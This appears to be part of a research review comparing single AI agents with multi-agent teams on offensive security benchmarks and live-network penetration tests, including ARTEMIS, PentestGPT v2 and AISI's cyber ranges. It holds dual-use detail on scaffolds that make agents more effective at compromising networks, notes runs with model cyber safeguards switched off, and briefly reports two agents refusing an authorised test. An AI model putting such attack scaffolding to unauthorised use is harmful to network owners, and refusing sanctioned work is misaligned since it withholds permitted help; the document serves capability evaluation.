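Some direct evidence suggests that systems do worse when they have to choose their own targets from a broad scope. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten websites modelled on real break-ins. The models solved nine of the ten when the testers pointed them at one website at a time. When they were given the whole domain that hosted the websites, they found fewer flags, and each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped between sites, tested surface-level issues and rarely followed a promising lead far enough.

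Wiz and Irregular suggest that a design able to handle several tasks at once might do better, but they didn't test one. The obvious baseline would be a script that starts a fresh agent on every site, or on every service in CTFExplorer. Its cost per flag depends on the share of sites with a weakness the agent can exploit. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, the script costs twice as much per flag as an agent sent only to those sites when the share is half, and 2.5 times as much when it is 40%. Below about 40%, the script would therefore save nothing over the wide search. The share is far lower on a network of 8,000 hosts, so a team has to be good at choosing targets as well as dividing them up.

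Dividing up the work can also narrow the search too early. In a real investigation, Wiz and Irregular gave an agent three directories from an initial scan of a server. The agent made about 500 tool calls on those directories in an hour and found nothing. A human investigator ran a wider scan and found an exposed login page with a default password in about five minutes. An executor that gets a short list of targets from its planner could easily make the same mistake.

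### ARTEMIS on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic test of a multi-agent team so far. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI had ten paid professionals, six existing agent configurations and their own multi-agent team, ARTEMIS, look for vulnerabilities on a university's live computer science network. The network had about 8,000 hosts on 12 subnets.

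ARTEMIS works as follows:

1. It writes a long, nested to-do list before the attack begins.
2. A supervisor picks tasks from the list and starts a sub-agent for each. A separate module writes the sub-agent's prompt.
3. The sub-agents, which are modified copies of Codex, work in parallel. As many as eight ran at once, and the average was 2.8.
4. A triage module rejects reports that are out of scope or duplicates, tries to reproduce the rest, and sends its objections back to the supervisor.
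5. If the supervisor declares the job finished while time remains, the scaffold summarises the work, clears the context and starts a new session.

The score adds up a complexity score and a severity weight for every valid finding:

$$S = \sum_i (TC_i + W_i)$$

The weight *W* is 8 for a critical weakness, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. If the participant carried out the attack, the complexity score *TC* is the difficulty of detection plus the difficulty of exploitation. If the participant only confirmed the weakness, *TC* is the difficulty of detection *minus* a fifth of the difficulty of exploitation. A critical weakness rated 2 for detection and 8 for exploitation is worth 18 points with a working attack and 8.4 without one. An exploited low-severity weakness rated 4 for both is worth 10.

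False reports score nothing, but they don't reduce the total either. This favours a system that submits a lot, so the number of valid findings and the number submitted belong next to the score:

| Participant | Model | Time counted | Submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | – | Up to 10 hours | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | Five supervisor models, sub-agents on Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 hours | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
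| ARTEMIS, one model | GPT-5 | 10 hours | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | Under 20 minutes | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | Just under 2 hours | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | Just under 2 hours | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

CyAgent is the single-agent system published with Cybench. The other three configurations found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo, a team with a fixed order of tasks, stalled during reconnaissance.

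The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second overall, with 82% of its reports valid, and beat nine of the ten professionals. It cost $59 an hour. The $18 an hour often quoted with this result is the cost of the GPT-5 version, which came seventh.

Five of the scaffolds used GPT-5, but only ARTEMIS, Codex and CyAgent found anything with it. The ARTEMIS team's score was 1.4 times Codex's and 2.7 times CyAgent's. Lin and colleagues reasonably attribute these differences to scaffolding, but the scaffolds differ in running time at least as much as in the number of agents. The ARTEMIS team's ten counted hours were over 30 times as long as Codex's run of under 20 minutes, and the team found two more valid weaknesses. At $18.21 an hour, those ten hours cost about $182, and Codex's run presumably cost a small fraction of that.

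Much of what kept ARTEMIS running doesn't require a team. Its sub-agents are modified copies of Codex, so the natural control is a single Codex agent restarted repeatedly over ten hours, in 30 sessions of 20 minutes, with notes from its earlier sessions and the same triage module. If those sessions found six distinct weaknesses, the GPT-5 team would no longer have a lead. A second control, with three Codex agents on separate subnets, would show what parallel work adds without a supervisor.

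The team had no clear advantage on single targets. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench challenges and CyAgent with GPT-5 solved 45.9%, which is consistent with 18 and 17 of 37 challenges. Lin and colleagues attribute this difference to chance. The larger gap on the network could be because teams help with breadth, but it could also be because persistence helps only on a large target.

The records contain a better sign that breadth mattered. When a scan found something noteworthy, ARTEMIS immediately started a sub-agent to investigate it in the background. One of the professionals, by contrast, noted a vulnerable directory server, moved on and never returned to it. But ARTEMIS also missed a critical finding by moving on. It reported only minor faults in a remote-control device called TinyPilot, although the device gave full access to a Windows machine. Eight of the ten professionals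 found that route, which required a graphical interface that ARTEMIS couldn't use.

Each configuration ran once on one network, so the study can't show how much the scores would vary, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are too small for significance tests. They attribute the 42-point gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS to the strength of the models. But the higher-scoring version also changed supervisor models between sessions and cost over three times as much. The study does show that a team of agents can keep producing valid findings on a real network for hours, which none of the single agents did with their standard settings.

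### Five systems on three sizes of target

Deng and colleagues used a less realistic but more controlled setup. They ran five published systems with each of four models on three benchmarks: the 104 XBOW websites, 13 practice machines that the attacker has to take over completely, and Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a network of five Windows machines. Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing accounts on company networks.

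Three of the systems are teams: PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise, which specialises in Active Directory. AutoPT is a single agent, and PentestGPT is an assistant that suggests steps to a human operator. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the five, taking the best of three trials:

| Model | Websites solved | Machines taken over, of 13 | Network hosts taken over, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
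| GPT-4o | 27–39% | 4–6 | 0–1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35–44% | 4–6 | 0–2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37–46% | 4–7 | 0–2 |
| GPT-5 | 40–49% | 4–8 | 1–2 |

The study doesn't divide these differences between the model and the system, but a standard analysis of variance on its 20 website scores can. The model accounts for 57% of the variation, the system for 37%, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 6%. Without GPT-4o, by far the weakest of the four models, the model's share falls to 23% and the system's rises to 71%. The shares mostly reflect how different the chosen models are, so they are weak evidence of how much architecture matters in general. "System" also covers tools and prompts as well as the number of agents.

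Deng and colleagues conclude that differences between systems shrink by more than half as models improve. They divide the gap by the lowest score, which gives 44% with GPT-4o and 22.5% with GPT-5. In percentage points, the gap fell only from 12 to 9. With GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in thinking mode, four of the five systems were still 9 to 11 points apart.

The systems do not clearly converge on the larger targets. The study gives the range with GPT-5 on the 13 machines as seven to eight, but this omits Cochise, which took over only four with every model. With all five systems included, the gap between the best and worst systems grew from two machines to four. On the Windows network, Cochise took over two hosts with GPT-5, while every other system took over one. This is probably due to its built-in Active Directory attacks, since the other two teams did no better than the single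 agent.

The strongest evidence against the need for a team comes from the researchers' own system, PentestGPT v2, which is a single agent. It keeps a tree of possible attacks and rates each branch by the steps remaining, the strength of the evidence, the share of the context already used and the record of success so far. After three attempts, it abandons a branch that still looks too difficult, but a newly found password can reopen it. A database outside the context stores every host, service and password, and the agent loads only the entries relevant to its current step. The researchers added these parts one at a time, using GPT-5.2 in thinking mode:

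| Configuration | Websites | Machines | Network hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with a command shell | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + tool interfaces and documentation | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + attack tree and difficulty ratings | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| + external memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |
| Best earlier team tested with this model | 61% | 9 | 2 |

The plain single agent in the first row matched the best earlier team of agents on the network and came within one machine of it on the second benchmark. The full version compromised at least twice as many hosts as that team. Developers often justify using several agents by pointing to lost passwords and early commitment to one idea, but this system addressed both problems with a single agent.

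This evidence also has gaps. Deng and colleagues left Cochise out of the tests with newer models because it is specialised, so the best earlier system on this network was never compared with PentestGPT v2 on equal terms. The teams also kept their original tools and default settings. The four hosts were the same in all three trials, which suggests that the result is repeatable, but only on this network. The agent identified an attack on the fifth host but ran out of tokens to carry it out, so it may have reached the kind of limit that a team is meant to overcome.

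Scaffolds can still greatly affect results on networks. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at first only Claude Mythos completed the firm's test of breaking into a live network, but a cheap scaffold then closed the gap between the models.

### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's ranges are easier to repeat than a test on a live network. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering a program. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the original evaluation used a standard agent loop with hacking tools and summarised the record when it grew too long. The results are therefore for a single agent, and they improved mainly with newer models and larger token budgets. In April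 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It has no planted route in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results that AISI published in December:

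| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in the headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out AISI's caveats. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't describe the public versions. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for and responding to intruders. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it gave them no passwords, so they began roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

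The coverage describes the models but not the scaffold. Even with "no human help", an agent that could start sub-agents may have done so during a 15-hour run. Anyone citing Zero Energy as a success for single agents or for teams would first need to check the scaffold's settings in AISI's technical report and look for delegated work in the run logs.

### Comparing architectures at the ceiling

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs as a single agent, so a team using it can't score higher. Its true success rate could still be somewhat below 100% (the 95% Wilson interval starts at 76%), but another dozen runs would be too few to detect an improvement that small.

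Multi-agent teams and single agents could still differ in time and cost. A team that solved Zero Energy in a median of 12 hours would beat the 15.4 hours in the table, assuming those runs used one agent. But running three separate copies of the agent and stopping at the first success would also save time, so the team would have to beat the median time of the fastest copy. About 21% of single runs finish within that time (1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.21). It is probably well below 15.4 hours, given that the fastest of the 12 runs took 5.3 hours.

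Using a weaker model would leave a team plenty of room to do better. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With ten runs on each side, though, the team would need 9 successes for a statistically significant difference, because 8 would give *p* = 0.07 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Counting completed steps instead of full solutions would give more information from each run, as long as the team gets credit only for steps that its agents could combine.

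More runs on the same range would still not show how systems perform on other networks. *AgentCyberRange*, an open suite from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, could help because it contains several ranges and records each run. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that frontier systems complete only some of its tasks, which include attacking websites and moving through internal networks. Newer models may already complete more of them.

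Harder ranges will also need defenders. On the university network, IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, and nobody was monitoring Zero Energy, so agents did not have to avoid detection on either network. Eight agents scanning at once are easier to detect than one, so a team that beats a single agent on these networks could lose to it when defenders are present.
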